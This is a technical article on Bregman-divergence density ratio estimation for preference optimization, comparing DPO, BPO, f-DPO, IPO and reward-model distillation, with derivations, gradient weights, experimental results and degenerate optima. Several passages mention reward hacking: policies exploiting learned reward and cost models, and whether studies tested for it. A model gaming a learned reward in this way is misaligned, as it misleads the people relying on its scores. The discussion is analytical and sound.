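Take a strictly convex function $h$ and draw its tangent at the estimated ratio $R$. The pointwise Bregman divergence is the height of $h$ above that tangent at the true ratio $R^*$:

$$B_h(R^*\,\|\,R) = h(R^*) - h(R) - h'(R)\,(R^*-R)$$

A strictly convex function touches its tangent at one point and lies above it elsewhere, so the divergence is zero at $R = R^*$ and positive otherwise. We score a model of the whole ratio by averaging $B_h$ over the distribution in the ratio's denominator.

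Three choices of $h$ give three well-known estimators:

- With $h(R) = (R-1)^2$, the divergence is the squared error $(R^*-R)^2$. This is least-squares importance fitting (LSIF).
- With $h(R) = R\log R - R$, it is $R^*\log(R^*/R) - R^* + R$. This is the basis of the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP).
- With $h(R) = \tfrac12[R\log R - (1+R)\log(1+R)]$, it is the error measure behind logistic regression.

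If the true ratio is 1/3 and an untrained model estimates 1, the three errors are 0.44, 0.30 and 0.09. Their sizes are not comparable, because multiplying $h$ by a constant multiplies the error by the same constant, but each error is zero only when the model estimates 1/3.

KLIEP proper also requires the estimated ratio to be non-negative and normalized, as *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) explains. Without that constraint, the method is unnormalized KL (UKL), which is what preference papers usually mean by KLIEP. The logistic $h$ satisfies $h(t) = t\,h(1/t)$. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) relates this property to a symmetry in which the error stays the same if the two distributions are swapped. The same paper credits Qin (1998) with connecting ratio estimation to classification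 for parametric models, and Menon and Ong (2016) with extending the connection to Bregman divergences.

Basu's power divergence (BA) connects KLIEP and LSIF through a parameter $\lambda > -1$, with $h(R) = (R^{1+\lambda}-R)/\lambda$. It gives KLIEP in the limit $\lambda \to 0$ and LSIF at $\lambda = 1$. (The formulas for $h$ differ by a straight line, which has no effect on the divergence.)

### How the true ratio drops out

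For preferences, the true ratio is $R_{\text{data}}$, the odds that people prefer the rejected answer. We can't observe these odds for a given pair, because each pair typically has a single label. Kim and colleagues remove $R_{\text{data}}$ from the objective as follows.

1. Average $B_h(R_{\text{data}}\|R_\theta)$ over the dataset's pairs and expand. The term $h(R_{\text{data}})$ does not depend on the policy, so drop it. What remains is the average of $h'(R_\theta)R_\theta - h(R_\theta) - h'(R_\theta)R_{\text{data}}$.
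2. Write the average of the last term as a sum over pairs. Each pair enters with probability $p(y_w \succ y_l)$, which is also the denominator of $R_{\text{data}}$. The two cancel and leave $p(y_l \succ y_w)\,h'(R_\theta)$.
3. Exchange the names of the two answers throughout the sum. The probability becomes $p(y_w \succ y_l)$ again, so the sum is once more an average over the dataset. Exchanging the answers also turns $R_\theta$ into $1/R_\theta$.

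The result contains only quantities that the policy and the reference policy can supply:

$$\mathcal{L}_h = \mathbb{E}\big[\,h'(R_\theta)\,R_\theta - h(R_\theta) - h'(1/R_\theta)\,\big]$$

Substituting each $h$ gives the losses below, up to constants. Scaled Basu (SBA), Kim and colleagues' own variant, divides BA by $s(\lambda+1)$ to keep its gradients about the same size as DPO's.

| Name | $h(R)$ | Loss for one pair |
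|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\tfrac12[R\log R-(1+R)\log(1+R)]$ | $\log(1+R_\theta)$ |
| KLIEP | $R\log R - R$ | $R_\theta + \log R_\theta$ |
| LSIF | $(R-1)^2$ | $R_\theta^2 - 2/R_\theta$ |
| BA | $(R^{1+\lambda}-R)/\lambda$ | $R_\theta^{\lambda+1} - \tfrac{\lambda+1}{\lambda}R_\theta^{-\lambda}$ |
| SBA | $(R^{1+\lambda}-R)/(s\lambda(\lambda+1))$ | $\tfrac{1}{s(\lambda+1)}R_\theta^{\lambda+1}-\tfrac{1}{s\lambda}R_\theta^{-\lambda}$ |

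Xiao and colleagues apply the same estimators to single answers in direct imitation learning. The exchange in step 3 is not available in that setting, and the method needs samples from both distributions.

### Same optimum, different weights

Every loss in the table is minimized when $R_\theta = R_{\text{data}}$ for all pairs, and matching all the order ratios determines the policy. This requires a policy flexible enough to match them and data that cover every pair in both orders.

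The gradient shows how the losses differ. For any $h$, a training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, by an amount proportional to $\beta$ times a weight. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive the weight as

$$W_h(R) = R^2\,h''(R) + \tfrac1R\,h''(1/R)$$

The table evaluates it at three values of $R_\theta$. The model gives the chosen answer a 91% chance of winning at $R_\theta = 0.1$, 50% at 1, and 9% at 10. For SBA, $s = 4$.

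| Loss | Weight | $R_\theta = 0.1$ | $R_\theta = 1$ | $R_\theta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $R/(1+R)$ | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| KLIEP | $1+R$ | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| LSIF | $2R^2+2/R$ | 20.0 | 4 | 200.2 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 | $\tfrac12\sqrt R$ | 0.16 | 0.5 | 1.58 |
| SBA, λ = 1.2 | $\tfrac14(R^{2.2}+R^{-1.2})$ | 3.96 | 0.5 | 39.6 |

In every row, the weight at 10 is ten times the weight at 0.1. The formula guarantees this ratio, which is why the losses share an optimum. If people prefer A to B in ten labels out of eleven, then at $R_\theta = 0.1$ the ten small pulls toward A exactly balance the one large pull toward B, for any $h$.

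The losses in the table differ in how much weight they give a pair that the model ranks confidently, whether correctly or not. DPO gives such a pair little weight if the ranking is correct. KLIEP's weight never falls below 1, and LSIF's grows again as the model becomes more confident, so on pairs labelled only one way these two losses keep falling without limit.

(Kim and colleagues give a different weight, $G_h = W_h/R$, which multiplies the gradient of $R_\theta$ itself. For DPO, $G_h$ is larger for confident pairs than for undecided ones, but $R_\theta$ also changes more slowly there, and the net effect on log-probabilities is the one in the table.)

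The weights matter when no policy can match every ratio. Suppose the implicit reward can only be a multiple of length. In half the pairs one answer is 10 words longer than the other, in the rest it is 30 words longer, and people choose the longer answer 90% of the time in both groups. The model has to make the reward gap three times as large for 30 words as for 10, so it can't fit both groups.

| Loss | Predicted preference, 10 extra words | Predicted preference, 30 extra words |
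|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 73.5% | 95.5% |
| KLIEP | 69.6% | 92.3% |
| LSIF | 68.0% | 90.5% |

LSIF fits the 30-word pairs almost exactly at the expense of the others, because its weights are largest where the reward gap is large. Its rewards differ only modestly from DPO's, but the factor $1/\beta$ magnifies the difference. At $\beta = 0.1$, ten extra words multiply an answer's policy-to-reference ratio by about 27,000 under DPO and about 1,900 under LSIF. LSIF doesn't always reward length less than DPO, though. If people were indifferent to 10 extra words but chose 30 extra words 95% of the time, LSIF would reward length more.

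### Two generalizations that can move the optimum

Two earlier methods, f-DPO and f-PO, generalized DPO with f-divergences, a family of distances between distributions that includes KL divergence. They differ from BPO in what they hold fixed.

f-DPO changes the penalty in the RLHF objective. It replaces the KL divergence from the reference policy with another f-divergence and then derives a DPO-style loss. The optimal policy therefore depends on $f$. In the earlier example with answers A and B, DPO's optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ favours A by 59,049 to 1. With forward KL, which averages over the reference policy's answers instead of the trained policy's, the optimum favours A by only about 22 to 1.

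f-PO keeps DPO's optimal policy as the target and measures the distance to it with an f-divergence. In its full form this needs a trained reward model and an estimate of $Z(x)$. A simplified form for preference pairs needs neither, but Kim and colleagues point out that it can lose the optimum. For the Jeffrey divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, minimizing the simplified loss in the example gives a fitted preference of 65% instead of 75%. At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy then favours A by about 490 to 1.

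### What the choice of h changed in practice

Kim and colleagues compared all three families on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data, then trained it for one epoch with each loss at $\beta = 0.1$. On 100 test prompts, they used GPT-4 to compare the resulting answers with the dataset's preferred answers and with the fine-tuned starting model's answers, judging each pair in both orders. They measured diversity by predictive entropy, which is higher when output is more varied.

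| Loss | Win rate against preferred answers | Win rate against starting model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.5% | – | 3.51 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.80 |
| BPO, KLIEP | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.90 |
| BPO, LSIF | 50.5% | 72.5% | 2.91 |
| BPO, BA | 51.0% | 75.5% | 2.80 |
| BPO, SBA | 57.0% | 77.0% | 3.01 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.35 |
| f-DPO, χ² | 53.5% | 72.0% | 2.37 |
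| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 54.5% | 76.0% | 2.53 |

f-DPO and f-PO traded quality against diversity. With forward KL the model stayed close to its starting point on both measures, as one would expect from its much weaker optimum. The BPO losses matched or beat DPO on all three measures.

Most of the differences within BPO are too small to interpret, since a win rate near 50% on 100 prompts has a standard error of up to five points. SBA's lead is larger, but its 57.0% is the best result from eight values of $\lambda$, the worst of which scored 46.0%. LSIF and SBA at $\lambda = 1$ scored 50.5% and 56.5%, even though they have the same $h$ apart from a factor of eight and so give the same relative weight to every pair. The gap must therefore come from the scale of the gradients or from chance, not from how the two losses measure the error of a ratio. Scale certainly mattered at higher values of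 $\lambda$, because unscaled BA failed to train from $\lambda = 1.2$ upward.

The best $\lambda$ also changed with the task. On dialogue, $\lambda = -0.5$ scored 48.0%, slightly below DPO. On GPT-J summaries of Reddit posts, it scored 61.0% against the preferred summaries, compared with 47.0% for DPO and 52.5% for f-PO. At $\lambda = -0.5$ and $s = 4$, the SBA loss is $\sqrt{R_\theta}$, the exponential loss used in boosting, and its weights vary less than those of any other SBA loss.

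Kim and colleagues' main result is a length-controlled win rate of 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The benchmark compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. The length-controlled score adjusts for judges' preference for long answers.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
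| DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 2,000 |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 1,777 |
| BPO on SimPO's ratio | 55.9% | 51.5% | 1,881 |

The 55.9% should be compared with SimPO's result, because BPO used SimPO's ratio here. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, without a reference policy, and its loss includes a fixed margin between the two answers. The 55.9% is therefore evidence about the choice of $h$ but not about ratios of policy to reference. The gain over SimPO is 2.2 points, and the longer answers may account for part of the larger gain in the raw score. With DPO's own ratio, BPO raised the length-controlled win rate on Mistral-7B from 15.1% to 19.1%.

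*TokenRatio* independently trained the same two model families with BPO and found less favourable results on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. On Mistral-7B, BPO averaged 58.3 and DPO averaged 59.3. On Llama 3 8B, BPO averaged 65.7 and DPO averaged 66.2. These benchmarks don't measure what a judge prefers, so both sets of results could be right.

Kim and colleagues also clipped $R_\theta$ from below during training, at 0.01 for dialogue. With ordinary clipping, a pair stops contributing once its implicit reward gap passes 4.6. This puts a bound on the ratio that the theory of the shared optimum doesn't include.

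None of these experiments tests reward hacking. The closest is the dialogue sweep over $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ increased, the implicit reward gaps spread more widely, and the win rate rose to 57.0% and then fell to 46.0%. But $\lambda$ changes the loss, not the amount of optimization, and the researchers did not plot quality against KL divergence from the reference policy.

### Safety labels, single tokens and agent turns

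Three methods from 2026 keep the Bregman construction and change the ratio. Nguyen and colleagues add safety. Their Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO) uses data in which each answer also has a label $s$, equal to 1 if it is unsafe, and subtracts a penalty $C$ from the reward of unsafe answers. The model ratio becomes

$$R_\theta^{\text{safe}} = R_\theta\; e^{-C(s_w-s_l)}$$

and the logistic $h$ then gives SafeDPO, an earlier method whose safety margin had been a heuristic. Before training, BSO swaps the labels of any pair in which people chose an unsafe answer over a safe one, and drops pairs in which both answers are unsafe. The swapped labels no longer follow the preference probabilities that the proof of optimality assumes.

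The main experiments use SBA with $\lambda = 0.2$ and $C = 30$. If the formula is taken literally, every pair with a safe winner and an unsafe loser starts training with a ratio of $e^{30}$, about $10^{13}$. Such a pair then has some $10^{15}$ times the weight of a pair with two safe answers. Gradient clipping limits the step size, but these pairs will dominate the step's direction in almost any batch.

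Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. BSO scored higher than SafeDPO and three other baselines on both helpfulness and safety. Both scores collapsed when $\lambda$ reached 0.6, and more severely at 1.0. The scores came from learned reward and cost models, which a policy can exploit. BSO also ranked first on the Llama model when DeepSeek-V4 was the judge, which is somewhat reassuring, but Nguyen and colleagues did not check whether learned scores and judged quality diverged during training.

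*TokenRatio* matches a ratio at each token. The two tokens it compares follow different prefixes, so the normalizing constants no longer cancel as they do for whole answers. It therefore multiplies the ratio by a correction that depends only on the prefixes. One version learns the correction with a small extra network, and the other estimates it from the KL divergence between the policy and the reference. The two versions performed almost identically, averaging 61.0 and 60.7 on Mistral-7B and 70.4 and 70.5 on Llama 3 8B, compared with 59.3 and 66.2 for DPO.

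*TokenRatio* also compared win rates with response length, which bears more directly on reward hacking. On 200 dialogue prompts, two judge models gave its method the highest length-controlled win rates, and its answers were shorter than those of competing methods. The choice of ratio may not explain this result, because the loss stops at the end of the shorter answer in each pair and so never directly raises the probability of the extra tokens in a longer chosen answer. The experiment compares only the final results of each method, so it doesn't show how quality changes during optimization.

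*Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends direct imitation learning to agents, which act over many turns. The method matches the policy-to-reference ratio of a whole trajectory, after raising each turn's factor to a power. The power is larger for turns to which the reference policy gave low probability, on the theory that the reference policy has learned these least well. The loss uses the UKL form of $h$, again uses rejected trajectories in place of samples from the reference policy, and assumes that the ideal policy gives each chosen turn a probability close to 1.

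With Qwen2.5-7B, the method scored 90.1 on unfamiliar household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator, compared with 88.8 for direct imitation learning and 86.6 for ETO, a form of DPO for agents. Without the turn weights it scored 89.3, with a spread of about one point over five runs, so the weights may have added little. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several sources, a Llama-2-7B model answered 33.8% exactly right, compared with 26.4% after DPO.

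Zhao and colleagues also found a smaller implicit reward gap between chosen and rejected trajectories than under DPO, which they interpret as a finer distinction between good and bad turns. ALFWorld's score records whether the agent completed the task, so it is closer to a true reward than a judge's opinion. The study did not compare this score with the implicit reward over the course of training, as a test for reward hacking would require.

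## How finite comparison data drive the estimated ratio to infinity

Every loss in the Bregman family leads to the same policy with unlimited data, but with a finite dataset there may be no best policy, because the loss keeps falling as the estimated density ratio grows. This happens when the data are separable, meaning the model can classify every training example correctly. It can happen even if the true ratio is moderate and the model can represent it exactly.

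### Two Gaussians and a straight line

Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, illustrate the problem with two Gaussian distributions in the plane. Both have unit variance, with $p$ centred at (0, 0) and $q$ at (3, 3). The log density ratio is a linear function:

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = 9 - 3x_1 - 3x_2$$

A logistic regression with two weights of −3 and an intercept of 9 can represent this exactly. Both densities are positive everywhere, so the support condition holds. The KL divergence between the distributions is 9 nats.

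Suppose we draw 20 samples from each distribution. A sample lands on the wrong side of the line halfway between the centres with probability 1.7%, so there is a 50% chance that all 40 land on the correct side. The chance that some line separates the two sets is higher. When a line does separate them, the logistic fit has no finite solution. Doubling the weights and intercept doubles every sample's log-odds in favour of its correct class, which lowers the loss, and each further doubling lowers it again.

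The fitted line may still be in roughly the right place, but the size of the ratio is wrong. At the point (1, 1) the true log ratio is 3, so $p$ is about 20 times as dense as $q$. A fit with the correct line but coefficients ten times too large gives a log ratio of 30, or a density ratio of about $10^{13}$.

Only samples on the wrong side can stop this growth. In this example they make up about one in 59, but if the centres were twice as far apart they would make up about one in 90,000. Choi and colleagues address this by passing all the samples through an invertible neural network that brings the two sets closer together, then training the classifier on the result. Because the network is invertible, the true ratio at each point stays the same. In the two-Gaussian example, this made a neural classifier's estimates noticeably more accurate.

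### Train-loss hacking

A flexible enough model can separate the samples even when the distributions are close. Masahiro Kato and Takeshi Teshima, in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, call the resulting failure train-loss hacking. For least-squares fitting (LSIF), the training loss for a ratio $r = p/q$ is

$$\tfrac12\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_q\big[r^2\big] - \hat{\mathbb{E}}_p\big[r\big]$$

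where the hats denote averages over samples. The second term rewards a high $r$ at the samples from $p$, and the first penalizes a high $r$ only at the samples from $q$. With continuous data the two sets share no points. A flexible network can therefore output 0 at every $q$ sample and any number $M$ at every $p$ sample, for a loss of $-M$. The logistic loss can't fall below zero, but it approaches zero in the same way, as $M$ goes to infinity. Capping the network's output doesn't help much, because the estimates at the $p$ samples tend to rise to the cap and stay there.

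Kato and Teshima's correction requires an upper bound on the true ratio. Choose a constant $C$ smaller than one over that bound. Then $q - Cp$ is positive everywhere, so the true average of $r^2$ over $q$ must be at least $C$ times its average over $p$, whatever the function $r$. If the sample averages violate this inequality, the network is fitting the two sets separately. The corrected loss replaces the offending difference with zero:

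$$-\hat{\mathbb{E}}_p\big[r - \tfrac{C}{2}r^2\big] + \max\Big\{0,\; \tfrac12\hat{\mathbb{E}}_q\big[r^2\big] - \tfrac{C}{2}\hat{\mathbb{E}}_p\big[r^2\big]\Big\}$$

With the correction, a network that could fit each point independently would settle at $r = 1/C$ on every sample from $p$. The estimate stays finite, but such a network would still not recover the true ratio.

Kato and Teshima tested the method on two Gaussians with centres one unit apart, a KL divergence of half a nat, using 1,000 samples from each. In 50 dimensions, a small neural network had a mean squared error of 8.7 without the correction and 1.6 with it, at the best setting of the constant. A less flexible kernel model had an error of 1.8 without the correction. If the error is an average over $q$, always estimating a ratio of 1 would give an error of 1.7, so in 50 dimensions the correction mainly kept the network from doing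 much worse than a constant guess. The correction helped more in an image task that used the ratio to distinguish aeroplanes from nine other classes. There it raised the network's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random aeroplane above a random other image, from 0.75 to 0.93.

### One label per pair

In DPO, the classifier's two sets are the pairs with the chosen answer first and the same pairs with the order swapped. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, each set will contain both orders once there are enough labels. With a single label, each set contains only one order, so a flexible model can separate the sets perfectly.

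Suppose ten annotators label the same pair and nine choose A. If $\Delta$ is A's implicit reward minus B's, the pair contributes $-9\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta)$ to the loss, which is smallest at $\Delta = \ln 9$, or about 2.2. If all ten choose A, the contribution is $-10\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which falls toward zero as $\Delta$ grows and has no minimum.

| Labels for A and B | Best reward gap | Log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 |
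|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 nats |
| 9 and 1 | 2.2 | 22 nats |
| 99 and 1 | 4.6 | 46 nats |
| 10 and 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 and 0 | infinite | infinite |

Even the finite gaps are large. At 22 nats, training has multiplied the odds of A over B by 3.5 billion.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that can assign any log-odds to any pair of answers has its lowest loss at the true log-odds of the preference, which are infinite if one answer always wins. The paper's guarantees for finite datasets apply to models whose scores stay within a fixed range.

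Unanimous labels are weak evidence of a unanimous preference. If 90% of people prefer A, ten labellers will all choose A about 35% of the time. If 75% prefer A, a single labeller will choose B a quarter of the time, and minimising the loss then pushes the reward gap toward infinity in the wrong direction.

The same reasoning applies to a whole dataset. If the model can give every answer its own reward, the data are separable whenever some ranking of the answers places each chosen answer above the one it beat. Such a ranking exists unless the comparisons contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The shortest cycle is two labels that disagree about the same pair.

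### Why β doesn't hold the policy back

DPO's loss depends on the log-ratio gap $g$ only through the product $\Delta = \beta g$. If the best $\Delta$ is finite, a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference, because $g = \Delta/\beta$. If the best $\Delta$ is infinite, $g$ is also infinite for every positive $\beta$. In RLHF, the KL penalty is a separate term that is weighed against a finite reward. DPO includes the penalty in its formula for the reward, and no term in its loss increases as the policy moves away from the reference.

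Azar and colleagues made this argument when they introduced IPO (Identity Preference Optimization). *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) restates it and adds that $\beta$ can slow training's approach to the degenerate solution but can't stop training from approaching it.

Under plain gradient descent on the log-ratio gap of a single pair, the reward gap grows roughly as the logarithm of training time, so reaching a fitted preference of 99% takes ten times as long as reaching 90%, and 99.9% takes ten times as long again. A log-ratio gap of 46 nats takes about $10^4$ units of time at $\beta = 0.1$ and about $10^{20}$ at $\beta = 1$. A large $\beta$ can therefore limit the log-ratio gap in any training run of realistic length, although it doesn't change the optimum.

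IPO makes the optimum finite by giving every labelled pair a fixed target. In Fisch and colleagues' notation, its loss is

$$\Big(g - \frac{1}{\tau}\Big)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays a part similar to that of $\beta$. At $\tau = 0.1$, a pair with one label has its optimum at 10 nats. A pair with a 9 to 1 split has its optimum at 8 nats, because one label in ten pulls toward −10. In general the best gap is $(2P-1)/\tau$, where $P$ is the share of labels for the first answer. The gap is therefore linear in the preference rate and no longer estimates its log-odds. Preferences of 99% and 100% give nearly the same gap, 9.8 and 10 nats, whereas under DPO they give 46 nats and infinity.

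A fixed target can also shrink the gap between two answers when new data agree with the existing ranking. Fisch and colleagues consider three answers where the second beats the first and the third beats the second. At $\tau = 0.1$, IPO places the best and worst answers 20 nats apart. Adding a direct comparison in which the third answer beats the first reduces this gap to 13.3 nats, because the new pair has its own target of 10 nats, even though the added comparison should increase confidence in the ranking.

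### The limit of each loss as $R_\theta$ approaches 0

When all the labels for a pair favor the same response, the model ratio $R_\theta = e^{-\Delta}$ shrinks toward zero during training. The table shows the loss for one such pair.

| Loss | $R_\theta = 1$ | $R_\theta = 0.1$ | $R_\theta = 0.01$ | Limit as $R_\theta \to 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, $\log(1+R_\theta)$ | 0.69 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0 |
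| KLIEP, $R_\theta + \log R_\theta$ | 1 | −2.2 | −4.6 | −∞ |
| LSIF, $R_\theta^2 - 2/R_\theta$ | −1 | −20 | −200 | −∞ |

When $R_\theta$ is near zero, $\log(1+R_\theta)$ is approximately $R_\theta$, so the logistic loss levels off. KLIEP's logarithm equals $-\Delta$, so its loss falls linearly as the reward gap $\Delta$ grows. LSIF's second term equals $-2e^{\Delta}$, so its loss falls exponentially. All three losses drive the gap toward infinity, but at different speeds. Under continuous gradient descent on one pair, KLIEP's gap grows in proportion to time, and LSIF's becomes infinite in a finite time.

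In the scaled Basu (SBA) family, the loss is bounded below for $\lambda$ between −1 and 0 and unbounded below for $\lambda \geq 0$. The unbounded losses still did well on dialogue in Kim and colleagues' experiments. KLIEP and LSIF at least matched DPO, and SBA at $\lambda = 1$, which has the same shape as LSIF, scored eight points higher.

The dialogue runs lasted only one epoch and clipped $R_\theta$ at 0.01, so these results don't show that the unbounded losses are safe. At $\beta = 0.1$, the clipping still allowed a log-ratio gap of 46 nats, which is as large as the gap that would be justified if 99 of 100 labels favored the chosen answer. If Kato and Teshima's account of capped models applies here, longer training would push many pairs to that limit regardless of how strongly people prefer the chosen answer.

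The non-negative correction would also carry over. Applied to LSIF on ordered pairs, it makes the optimal reward gap $\ln(1/C)$ for a pair with one label. With $C = 1/9$, a single label would produce the same gap as a 9 to 1 split of labels.

### Degenerate optima and distillation

Fisch and colleagues describe DPO's optimum when no answer appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each answer. A policy then minimizes the loss if and only if it gives every rejected answer zero probability and every chosen answer a positive probability, however small.

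Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen and rejected answers a probability of 1% each. A policy that gives them 90% and 0.01% has a loss of 0.34 at $\beta = 0.1$. A policy that gives them 0.01% and $10^{-50}$ has a loss of 0.00003, even though it puts nearly all its probability on answers outside the pair.

Their remedy is to train an explicit reward model first and then distil it into the policy. For any two answers, the policy's implicit reward gap should match the difference between the reward model's scores:

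$$\big(r_1 - r_2 - \beta g\big)^2$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores, and $g$ is again the log-ratio gap between the answers. If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the target reward gap is 1.5, so the target for $g$ is 15 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. IPO is the special case in which the chosen answer always scores 1 and the rejected answer 0. If the training pairs cover all possible answers, the optimum is the policy RLHF would find with that reward model.

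Distillation moves the separability problem to the reward model, whose scores can also diverge when it is trained on the same labels. But developers can choose the reward model's size, regularization and stopping point separately from the policy's, and once they freeze the reward model, the policy has a finite target.

Fisch and colleagues also tested pessimistic DPO (p-DPO), which keeps the labels and adds a penalty on the forward KL divergence. This divergence becomes infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to any answer the reference policy can produce. In a simplified analysis, the best reward gap is $\ln(\alpha-1)$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means a stronger penalty. At $\alpha = 10$, the gap is again $\ln 9$.

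The main experiment used PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, to summarize Reddit posts. A reward model trained on human preferences acted as an oracle, relabelling the data and later scoring the policies. Fisch and colleagues then built seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, in which the longer summary was preferred between 20% and 80% of the time.

When the longer summary won at most half the pairs, every version of distillation scored significantly higher than DPO and IPO. The best was usually an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best. Avoiding infinite rewards can't explain the whole gain, because p-DPO and IPO both have finite optima, and p-DPO did no better than the distillation methods. In the ensemble, the reward model that best matched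 the policy often had the opposite length bias from the training data, so part of the benefit probably came from correcting biased labels.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added bias, the differences were small. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble method beat the fine-tuned starting model 65.8% of the time, single-model distillation did so 65.6% of the time, and DPO 64.2%. In direct comparisons, the ensemble beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%, and single-model distillation tied with DPO at 48.2% each. The policy that DPO training produced was therefore about as good as one with a finite target, whatever DPO's theoretical optimum.

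### Early stopping and shared parameters

One reason is that people stop training before reaching the optimum. In the summarization experiment, Fisch and colleagues used a validation set to choose both $\beta$ and which checkpoint to keep. Stopping early keeps every ratio finite, but its size then depends on training time as well as on how strongly people prefer an answer. If people prefer one answer 60% of the time and another 99% of the time, and each wins its only comparison, the two labels give the model the same information, so any difference in the fitted gaps must come from the starting model or from other pairs.

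When a model's parameters are shared across pairs, the reward gap it fits for one pair also depends on the others. In the summarization data, before Fisch and colleagues changed the proportions, the longer answer won 61% of the comparisons in which the lengths differed noticeably. A model whose only input was which answer was longer would fit a reward gap of $\ln(61/39)$, or 0.45, even with one label per pair, because the longer answer wins in some pairs and loses in others. A language model can learn general features like length, but it may have billions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training pairs, so it can also learn what distinguishes each individual winner.

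Shared parameters can also cause problems long before the model fits the labels. Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words policy, which draws every word independently from the same distribution. Suppose the vocabulary has four words that start out equally likely, the chosen answer is "yes it is" and the rejected answer is "no it is". Training then raises the score of "yes" and lowers the score of "no" by the same amount.

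| Change in score | Probability of "yes it is" | Probability of "yes yes yes" | Fitted preference at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 15% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 75% | 65% |

During training, the chosen answer becomes slightly more likely and then much less likely, while the fitted preference is still far from the 100% the label implies. Fisch and colleagues show that this decline is faster when the two answers are similar. Stopping training early enough to protect nearly identical pairs will therefore leave the model underfitted on pairs whose answers have little in common.

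## Responses that the data never compare

An estimated density ratio can be wrong even when every fitted value is finite, because the data may contain no information about some answers. When a classifier is trained to separate two sets of samples, those samples provide information about the ratio only near them. Elsewhere, the classifier's output depends on its starting point and architecture. This often does little harm, because statisticians rarely need the ratio where neither distribution produces samples. Under DPO, however, an inflated ratio on an unseen answer makes the model produce that answer more often.

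Pairwise losses leave even more undetermined, because they depend only on the difference in implicit reward between the two answers in a pair. Suppose a prompt has five possible answers, and the data compare A with B and C with D. Five probabilities that sum to one have four degrees of freedom, and the loss constrains only two, the ratio of A to B and the ratio of C to D. It doesn't constrain how the total probability is divided among the first pair, the second pair, and E. If the combined probability of A and B falls from 60% to 20% and both ratios stay the same, the other answers gain 40 percentage points and the loss doesn't change. Many preference datasets have one pair per prompt, so apart from what the model generalizes from other prompts, the loss constrains a single ratio among an enormous number of possible answers.

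### The null space of the comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues put this in terms of linear algebra. Let $f$ be a vector with one entry, $\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for every combination of prompt and answer. Each comparison becomes a vector $q_i$ with +1 at the chosen answer, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The loss is then

$$\sum_i g\big(\beta\, q_i^{\top} f\big)$$

where $g$ is the negative log-sigmoid for DPO, a squared error for IPO and a hinge for SLiC. Stack the vectors $q_i$ as the rows of a matrix $Q$. If $Qu = 0$, adding $u$ to $f$ leaves every comparison unchanged. The set of such vectors is the null space of $Q$, and it is huge, because $Q$ has one column for every possible answer and only one row for every label.

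Their Proposition 1 says that infinitely many minima of the loss place weight on answers outside the data if the null space contains a non-zero vector that involves only compared answers and if every prompt has some answer that the data omit. The proof starts from any minimum and adds a null-space vector that lowers the probability of at least one compared answer. The probabilities may then no longer sum to one, so the proof adjusts the probability of an unseen answer to restore the sum, which also does not change the loss.

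Their example has three answers and two contradictory labels, one ranking $y_1$ above $y_2$ and the other the reverse. If the reference policy gives these two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest when the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (ε, ε, 1 − 2ε), for any positive ε, therefore have the same loss. At ε = 0.001, the model gives the third answer 99.8% of the time, although nobody judged it.

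The condition on compared answers always holds, because adding the same constant to the log ratios of all the compared answers to a prompt changes none of their differences. Rafailov and colleagues describe this condition as the harder one to satisfy and use the contradictory labels to satisfy it. Those labels instead keep the best gap finite, so that the loss has an exact minimum.

To see whether training reaches such solutions, they built a small tree in which a policy makes three choices in a row, each from three actions, giving 27 possible sequences. They first trained a recurrent neural network on three demonstration sequences, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single preference between two of them, which is an extreme case of scarce data. At β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, often concentrating it on a few.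 The probabilities of the two compared sequences could fall sharply. DPO's results were noisy, and in some runs the chosen sequence kept much of its probability, which is expected if the loss has many equally good solutions.

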